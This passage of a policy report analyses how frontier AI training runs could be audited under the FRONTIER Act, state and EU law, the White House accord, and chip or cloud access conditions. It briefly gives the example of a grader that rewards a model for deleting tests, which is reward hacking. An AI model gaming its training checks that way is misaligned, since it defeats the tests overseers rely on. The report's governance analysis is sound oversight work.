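The FRONTIER Act is most generous to auditors on liability. A licensed independent verification organization, or IVO, would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity makes some sense, because few organisations would enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but it also removes a strong reason to be careful.

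The bill instead relies on the threat of losing a licence. If a model turned out to be unacceptably risky, its IVO could lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

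The evidence is strongest for assigned auditors, pooled fees and random re-checks, which the Gujarat researchers tested together and found effective. Cooling-off periods and licences are also worth having, but a developer could easily satisfy both and still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

### Government auditors or competing private ones

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants the government to carry out the audits. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill that he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release, along with information about training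 and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to assess each model's potential for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The case for government auditors is strong where audits involve secrets. A private evaluator may not know which details of a weapon are dangerous, and shouldn't necessarily find out. There are also few companies to audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster than building a private auditing industry from scratch.

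The best objection to government review is that its quality depends on the staff who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Gottheimer's bill has a similar exception. If the NSA could properly review four models in 60 days and developers submitted six, two could be released without a completed review. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a draft bill from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which gives some idea of what lawmakers think a capable agency would cost.

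Government auditors may also not be neutral. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 within days of its launch, citing national security, and Anthropic complained that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. The NSA also has its own uses for models that are good at hacking, and an agency that wants to keep a capability for itself may not be impartial about whether the public should hear about it.

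Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the IVO model for years, argues for a competitive market of licensed verifiers. It says AI changes faster than lawmakers can rewrite rules, so the law should set one public standard, let verifiers compete to develop better methods, and revoke the licences of those whose work doesn't hold up in practice. Hadfield, who developed the model with colleagues at Fathom, adds that more money for CAISI wouldn't be enough, because adequate tests don't exist yet. She thinks a market would attract the investment and talent to invent them.

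Fathom's argument depends on being able to tell which verifiers do good work, but catastrophes are too rare to show this. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. Over five years, the careful verifier has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has about a 90% chance. Developers can see immediately, however, which verifier asks fewer awkward questions. Competition would then improve verifiers' methods for pleasing clients at least as quickly as their methods for finding danger.

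The FRONTIER Act offers a possible answer, since it would let the official who licenses IVOs order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. If the official ordered these assessments at random, and the second assessor didn't depend on the developer for work, they would resemble the re-measurements in Gujarat. The bill permits such checks but doesn't require them.

Some critics worry more about delays than leniency. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, warns that a handful of assessors with waiting lists of several months could hold back new companies. However, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO. The newsletter proposes letting developers take valid evidence with them when they change assessors, because the threat of leaving keeps an assessor honest. But developers could just as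 easily leave an assessor for being too strict. OpenAI, which would itself face these audits, supports the plan to require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Private auditors and the government could also share the work. Scott Kupor, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that private auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, MeriTalk reports. For training runs, the work could be divided by the question being audited. A government office or an assigned accounting firm could count chip-hours, since there are few ways to do it and competition adds little. Judging whether a run was safe is a young science that would benefit from several groups trying different methods, provided that the developer doesn't choose which group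 examines its run.

### Finding enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for organisations that specialise in assessing frontier AI. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have the same roles as the development team, because auditors cannot assess a role they lack the expertise to understand. If a training run involves 20 roles, auditing five developers would take 100 auditors. Brundage and colleagues want several auditors at each company for AAL-3, and two full teams per company would bring the total to 200. Those people would have little time left to develop new tests, work at government institutes or check each other's audits.

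The companies are hiring from the same small group. Celia Ford, writing in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), lists economists and philosophers who have recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She puts median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote work on frontier AI auditing with Brundage, has joined OpenAI. Ford points out that experts may hesitate to criticise the companies if they think they have a good chance of being hired by one.

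A long cooling-off period would reduce that temptation, but it might also put people off becoming auditors. Restrictions must also cover people who move from an AI company to an auditor, since someone who has just left OpenAI may own its shares and have friends whose work is being audited. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. They would also bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

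Higher pay would help, and raising the salaries of 200 auditors by $200,000 each would cost $40 million a year, less than the pretraining run in the larger example. But Ball's stated reason for joining OpenAI was that the important decisions happen inside the companies, where outsiders can't see them. Embedded evaluators see some of those decisions without joining the company, so embedding may attract people whom a salary alone would not. Rotating them among developers every year or two would make them less likely to be captured, but each newcomer would spend months learning systems that the last evaluator already understood.

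## What laws and pledges require of auditors today

Embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies agreed to have them. A law could give auditors a right to the records without the developer's consent, and could require someone to act on the findings. How far an existing rule does this depends on which developers it covers, what an outsider must examine, who may examine it, when the examination takes place, and what happens after a bad finding.

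Most rules on advanced AI apply to the release of a model, which is a public event with a date. A rule can also cover the training run, by requiring the developer to keep records of it or letting an outsider examine it while it is under way. Such a rule is strongest if a bad finding can stop the run.

### Law in force: California and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). They must also report incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the report published with a new model has to state how far outside evaluators were involved. But SB 53 doesn't require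 anyone to hire an auditor.

Under SB 53, an auditor can test whether a developer follows its own published framework, and a developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For example, if the framework promises to halt training at step 200,000 for safety tests, skipping the halt is unlawful. But there is very little to enforce when a framework promises only "appropriate testing", so the law gives developers some reason to promise less.

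The EU AI Act requires a developer whose model is in the systemic-risk tier to test the model, assess and reduce risks from its development and use, and protect it from theft. The developer must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This documentation covers the design of the training process, the data and the number of operations used, so it includes much of what an auditor of the run would want. However, the developer may do all the testing itself.

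The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, when those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. After a bad finding, it can make the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, several times the cost of the $67 million pretraining run in the larger example.

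These powers are much weaker before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and restricting or withdrawing a model means little while it is still in training. But the developer has to notify the Commission as soon as it expects to cross the compute threshold, and the Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run. How these rules fit with the exemption is debatable. A developer that trains a model purely for internal use and never sells it may well be outside the Act.

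Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and didn't find one. Because only a few hundred specialists are available, developers could use the second exemption quite often.

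The outside evaluators test the model but don't audit the training run. Under the code, developers should also run lighter tests at set points during development. They can base these points on the amount of compute used so far, and can run the tests without outside evaluators.

### Law not yet applicable: New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires disclosures and incident reports similar to California's, but not an audit. According to Broadband Breakfast, it also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has staff who know how to examine a reluctant company, though probably few who could interpret a training log.

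Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of developers' compliance with its frontier-AI safeguards, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the law. Their involvement may explain why it passed, and is also a reason to look closely at how demanding the safeguards are.

A yearly audit will mostly look at runs that are already over. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds California's threshold, takes about 43 days on 100,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. If the run and the audit are scheduled independently, the chance that a given yearly report date falls during the run is 43/365, or about 12%. The auditor can still examine the records afterwards if the developer kept them, but by then the developer has already made its decisions about whether to pause or continue.

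### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of examination

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and is not yet law. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as California and would create two separate examinations.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
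| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Are the framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Examiner | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer | A licensed independent verification organization |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds |
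| First recipient of the report | The developer | The government and the developer at the same time |
| Required reply | None | A written account of planned fixes within 14 days, on which the IVO gives an opinion within seven more |

The largest developers would need both a compliance auditor and an IVO. Each would have a right to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for its work, including checkpoints, reward code and scheduler logs if it could show a need for them. That is considerably more access than any of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has now. The developer could require compliance auditors to read records on its premises and could restrict their notes. An IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

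The bill is less clear about how much of a compliance audit the government would see. One provision has the developer send officials the redacted report, and another gives them access to a redacted version on request. But a third has the developer send an unredacted copy of anything it must publish and has redacted, which includes the audit report. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted some of the auditing provisions clarified.

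The standard for adequacy is harder to define. An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Few auditors are trained to estimate a product's benefits, and halfway through a run nobody knows what the finished model will be good for. A developer that expects its next model to cure diseases could justify almost any risk under this test, and the IVO would have little evidence to dispute that expectation.

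### How far the bill reaches into training

The bill's definition of a "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a model above the threshold, so a company can qualify as soon as a run starts. An IVO would base the frequency of its reports partly on the risks of development.

The framework that the auditors check need not say much about training. It has to explain how the developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but not how it decides whether to start a run or resume one after an alarming result. Careful developers would cover these decisions anyway, but a developer could omit them and still pass its compliance audit, leaving it to the IVO to object that the framework was inadequate.

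If the IVO objects, the developer has to reply with the fixes it has made or intends to make. The bill doesn't list refusing to make fixes as a violation, but the Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could close that gap. Failing to give the IVO access, or misleading the government about the assessment, would cost up to $1 million a day. Over the 43-day example run, that could reach $43 million, about a fifth of what the run costs.

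One provision would bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This resembles a licence to train, but auditors have no role in it. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The penalty for not having one would be $10,000 a day, which for the example run comes to $430,000, or 0.2% of the run's cost.

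The bill would let officials raise the compute thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even though it would require them to take account of improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. As the thresholds stand, the audits could miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 is the part of the FRONTIER Act that could stop a training run. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

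Suppose an IVO working inside the developer reaches this conclusion on day 20 of the 43-day run and refers it to the Secretary on day 23. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close. On day 25, the Secretary issues a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it for as long as a new finding supports it.

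The penalty for defying the order is up to $10 million per violation per day, so continuing for the remaining 18 days could cost the developer $180 million. A person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer could not simply train one as a substitute.

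The order on day 25 might not be valid. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the run has used only about 8.6 × 10^25 by day 25 and doesn't pass the threshold until day 29. The definition also requires that the model be available or used in commerce, which an unfinished model may not be. The developer's lawyers could argue that no frontier model exists yet for the Secretary to suspend. The government would reply that the bill plainly covers companies that have begun training, and that a power over "development" would mean very little if it applied only to finished models. The government's reading is stronger, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

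The Secretary has to consider an IVO's referral but isn't bound by it, and could act without one. A cabinet member, informed by an auditor, would therefore decide whether to stop the run. Some people will prefer that, since an auditor has no democratic mandate to stop a $208 million project. The bill does require the government to show its reasons, which Anthropic complained it had largely failed to do over Fable 5. The Secretary would have to give the developer everything the order relied on and prove at the hearing that the evidence was adequate.

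### Where the bill stands

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. In September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won control of both chambers from January in the November elections, which gave them less reason to compromise.

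His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds new models largely by itself, and have it audited. Auditors could then examine training much more closely. Trahan's outline of 19 November would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which is the main thing missing from the IVO provisions. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new session opens on 3 January must be reintroduced.

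The two authors disagree mainly over state law. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits, so it could displace the Illinois audits before they start. Trahan's outline would let stronger state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. AVERI asked that state laws at least stay in place until their federal replacements are ready. If the July version became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. The largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so their deadline would fall in August 2028 or later if officials used all their time.

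Industry groups want a single national rulebook, and for audits they have a point. If ten states each required a separate yearly audit of five developers, the audits would cost $30 million a year at $600,000 each, Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic audit. The developers could easily afford this, but it would be harder to find people for 50 audits, most of them covering the same questions. States could avoid much of the duplication by accepting each other's audits.

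Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, without any audit. It covers systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a model still in training would generally not be covered. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, is also drafting a bill on testing and auditing.

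Two California bills from 2025 dealt more with auditors than with the developers they audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have gained a legal defence if sued over harm. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill would have required developers to submit training runs to an auditor. Governor Newsom's 2026 panel came closer with its recommendation on disclosing compute, but that recommendation has no legal force.

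### The White House accord

The voluntary pledge with the widest backing is one page long. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
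3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's first layer explicitly names training, and its third has an outsider check the first, so as written it covers more of training than SB 53 does. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It doesn't define an independent auditor, set a method or require publication. The company chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

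The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
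| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The auditor starts a month before the standards are in place, so there may be very little to audit in January, though the early start could be useful if the company lets the auditor comment on drafts. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A 43-day run that began on 1 January would end on 12 February, after the board committee had met and quite possibly before the committee had received anything from the auditor.

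According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This is looser than the accord's wording, which requires the auditor to assess whether the company's controls work. OpenAI could probably meet the deadline by pointing to its embedded assessors, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. But none of the assessors' four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and the third layer requires something close to that check.

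The administration also has a separate framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House would share it only with a select group of companies. Outsiders can't tell how demanding a standard a model must meet to pass.

Supporters of the accord can fairly say that it got six competitors to accept outside auditors within months, while Congress has yet to hold a vote. The accord's text says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Critics doubt that companies will police themselves while racing each other. Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing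 AI's worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, a voluntary system that is adequate in 2026 may not remain so for long.

### What the developers have asked for

OpenAI backed a federal mandate for third-party audits for the first time in September 2026. CBS News reports that it supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a developer's safety protocols are good enough, though not the whole bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has argued for "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become the national standard.

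Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 has a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in essays published in September and November, calling for evaluators embedded in the companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one.

Of the proposals, the wait affects training most directly. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would keep it out of the company's AI research until 30 May, and embedded evaluators could use that time to look for faults the model might otherwise pass on to its successor. The wait would end on 30 May regardless of what they found, unless another rule made its end depend on their report. The developer could also start its next run during the wait with help from older models.

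To check the wait, an auditor would need some of the compute accounting described earlier, including a complete log of which model ran each research job. A six-monthly report could arrive well after the wait was over, so someone already on site should do the check.

The largest developers may have self-interested reasons to ask for regulation. They can afford audits that would burden a smaller rival, and a law they helped to write is unlikely to surprise them. Still, Anthropic says its lower threshold would cover more of its own models than of most competitors', and a compulsory audit would give outsiders rights that both companies now grant only by contract.

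### Whether any run depends on an auditor's finding

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Outside examination | Effect of a bad finding on a run in progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required | None, unless the developer's framework provides for one |
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission may appoint experts | Uncertain; the strongest remedies concern the market |
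| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | None required | None |
| Illinois law | Audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | No automatic halt |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, being rewritten | Yearly audit; IVO for the largest developers | The Secretary may suspend development if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent tests of each model, with exceptions | No automatic halt |
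| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor or evaluator | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

No law or pledge now in force requires a training run to wait for an auditor's approval, or to stop if an auditor objects. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but only for an imminent catastrophe, and only if the Secretary agrees. An auditor might find that a grader rewards the model for deleting tests, and that engineers resumed the run 29 hours before the head of safety signed off. Both faults are serious, but neither is likely to count as an imminent catastrophe. Under every rule in the table, the developer could lawfully finish the run while considering its reply, unless its own framework prohibited this.

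That last condition gives a willing developer a way to bind itself. It could promise in its published framework to stop any run above a certain size at set checkpoints and resume only when a named outside auditor has approved the results. The promise would be enforceable in California, where breaking it would violate SB 53. However, the fine of up to $1 million is small compared with a $208 million run, and the developer could later amend the framework if it published its reasons.

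## How access to chips and data centres can be made conditional

An access condition makes chips, cloud capacity or permission to train available only if the developer meets a stated requirement, such as a satisfactory audit. A regulator that finds fines too weak could use an access condition instead of asking for larger fines.

A fine deters a developer only if it outweighs what the developer expects to gain by breaking the rule. Withholding chips until the developer meets a condition works however large that gain is, as long as the developer has no other source of chips. With fines, the developer benefits from delay because the run continues while the regulator investigates, but with an access condition the run has to wait until somebody produces the required evidence. A mistaken or late audit therefore harms the developer more under an access condition.

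Making access to chips and data centres conditional on audits requires someone who can deny or cut off access, an audit finding that triggers that power, and a law or contract that links the two. Existing law provides some of these powers but hardly ever ties them to an audit of training.

| Point of control | Who holds the switch | Audit finding that could operate it | US law in early December 2026 |
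| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sale or export | The seller, under a government licence | The buyer's last large run broke the rules | Export licences, which depend on the chip, the destination and the buyer |
| Cloud contract | The compute provider | The customer has no valid audit certificate for a run of this size | Checks for links to China and certain other countries |
| Data-centre permit | A planning authority, grid company or licensing agency | The operator hosted a run without an audit | Ordinary planning and power rules |
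| Licence to begin a run | A national regulator | The plan or a checkpoint fails the safety standard | None |
| Licence inside the chip | Whoever holds the signing key | The auditor hasn't approved the next stage | None |

### Chip sales and export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, already decides which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes some of these sales depend on a third party's finding. The rule covers exports to China and Macau of NVIDIA's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS used to refuse these exports by default, but since January it has considered them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test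 a sample and confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The laboratory measures the chips' speed and memory, not what the buyer trains. To make the sale depend on training, the law would have to require a second certificate, from an auditor who had examined the buyer's last large run. Even then, the requirement would control only future deliveries. Suppose a buyer with 80,000 chips fails its audit and loses an order for another 20,000. A run that would have taken 43 days on 100,000 chips now takes 54. Smuggling weakens the requirement further. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

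Heim and colleagues discuss a policy under which the United States and its allies would export the best chips only to countries that supervised their compute providers to an agreed standard, much as a country's access to the American banking system depends on its controls on money laundering. They warn that this could hurt American chipmakers, and that it would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips.

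The widest attempt to make access to chips conditional was never enforced. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and controlled the weights of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

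The withdrawal also ended a 2024 scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips more easily. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that these data centres might have to let American officials in to check whether they were meeting the scheme's conditions, so the scheme was closer to an audit than most export rules are.

The replacement deals with companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).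 At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 750 chips would take 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule affects customers far smaller than those covered by the EU and California laws.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule says that the exporter has to find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the exporter is presumed to have known about the prohibited use. An audit condition could use the same presumption, so that a developer that withheld its training logs would be treated as if it had failed the audit.

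The rule requires exporters to ask only one thing about training, which is whom the model is for. A customer from an unrestricted country counts towards the threshold if it trains models for a Chinese company. The exporter doesn't have to ask what data the customer uses or whether it stops training for safety tests.

The extent of BIS's authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to change this. If a court ruled that BIS needed that bill, the government would lose its main legal basis for controlling cloud access through chip exports.

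### Monitored data centres in the Gulf

The closest working example of conditional access with outside monitoring is in the Gulf. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, runs part of its Shaheen III supercomputer on American chips under an export licence. A security consultant approved by the US Commerce Department oversees the installation. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, operates under a security framework it developed with the American and Emirati governments.

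Most of the public detail comes from Alvarez & Marsal, which has a commercial interest in these arrangements. The firm is KAUST's approved consultant, and its team helped design G42's controls while at another company. Its paper proposes making the consultant's role permanent, which would create more work for firms like it. The firm discloses all this and tells readers to weigh its analysis accordingly.

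The kind of monitoring it describes includes:

- screening users and the organisations they belong to before they get access
- approving each project separately, instead of giving a user general access
- checking the chips against an inventory of serial numbers
- controlling the export of trained weights
- reporting continuously to the licensing authority

KAUST built on a committee that has reviewed research projects since 2009. According to the paper, KAUST's licence also required "AI model controls", so the monitoring covers somewhat more than users' identities. The paper doesn't describe those controls.

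In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls on the department to publish them.

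A cluster of 35,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days.

A US rule of July 2026 makes easier access to advanced chips depend on who the buyer is, including its nationality. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the country's government agencies and a list of approved companies receive these chips without a licence. Other companies can apply to join the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then considers American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so. Two Emirati AI companies on the list must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on it.

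Suppose an approved researcher at a monitored data centre declares that a model's training data contains no virology papers, then trains the model on some. A test during the run gives an alarming result, and the researcher resumes the run the next morning. The monitor has confirmed the researcher's identity, employer and project. A project reviewer might have asked what the model was for, and controls on the weights might keep the model inside the data centre. But the published conditions don't require anyone to compare the training data with the declaration, recompute a training step or ask who restarted the run.

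An audit condition could borrow the arrangement used in the Gulf, where a government-approved outsider works inside the data centre and the operator's supply of chips depends on continued compliance. However, Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large new project would need 12 to 36 months to reach verified operation, mainly because few people understand export law, AI security and cloud systems well enough. They also admit that the problem of checking what customers do with the chips is only partly solved, since reading customers' inputs and outputs conflicts with confidentiality.

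### Compute providers as intermediaries

A cloud contract gives finer control than a chip sale, because the provider keeps the chips and can withdraw them. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could stand between regulators and developers as banks do between regulators and people who move money. They give providers four roles: protecting the models in their data centres, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. An audit condition would use the last three roughly as follows:

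1. A customer asks for enough chips to train a large model. The provider establishes who the customer is and who ultimately owns it.
2. The customer declares what it will use the chips for. If it plans a run above the threshold, it shows a certificate from an approved auditor.
3. The provider counts the operations available to the customer and checks whether the pattern of use fits the declaration.
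4. If it doesn't fit, the provider asks for an explanation. It can then report the customer to the regulator, reduce the number of chips or close the account.

Heim and colleagues describe most of these steps, though not the auditor's certificate. In their version, a provider refuses to supply large-scale compute until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained approval.

Identity checks come first because a developer that fails an audit could return under another name. Customers can fake names, billing addresses and the internet addresses they connect from. Banks commission reports on who really owns a risky client, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers do the same. Very few customers need tens of thousands of chips, so this is affordable. A $200,000 investigation would add 0.1% to the cost of the $208 million run.

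When a company can't tell its customers apart, a restriction on some of them can cut off everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models, including Fable 5, for all users in response to an order that applied only to foreign nationals, because it couldn't reliably identify every user's nationality, Alvarez & Marsal report.

Counting compute is easier, since a provider's bills already give an upper limit on the size of any run. But a developer could split a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP run equally among three providers, carrying the checkpoint from one to the next. Each provider would count only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider would then see a customer using 100,000 chips, fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, which is reason enough to ask for the certificate.

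Workload classification means inferring what kind of job chips are doing from outside signs, such as how steadily they work and how much traffic passes between them. Heim and colleagues report, based on six interviews with providers, that many already collect such data to improve their service. Published classifiers have reached about 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs that researchers ran themselves. A provider that classified 400 large jobs a year with a 5% error rate would get 20 wrong, and each false alarm could lead it to report an innocent customer.

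Cloud providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data. Their systems keep customers' work private, and their contracts allow access only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines running, or when the law requires it. A customer whose model is worth billions would be unlikely to rent chips on other terms, especially from a company that also builds models. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove particular facts without revealing anything else. Until then, the provider can check that a certificate exists and that the run is the declared size, but someone else has to check what the run is training the model to do, such as whether its grader rewards deleting tests.

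A provider can easily close an account, but it can't block one model within an account without seeing what is running. If a developer trains on 15,000 chips and serves the public from 54,000 others in the same account, closing the account stops both. A contract could avoid this by requiring a separate account and a separate group of chips for every run above the threshold.

### An executive order and a vetoed bill

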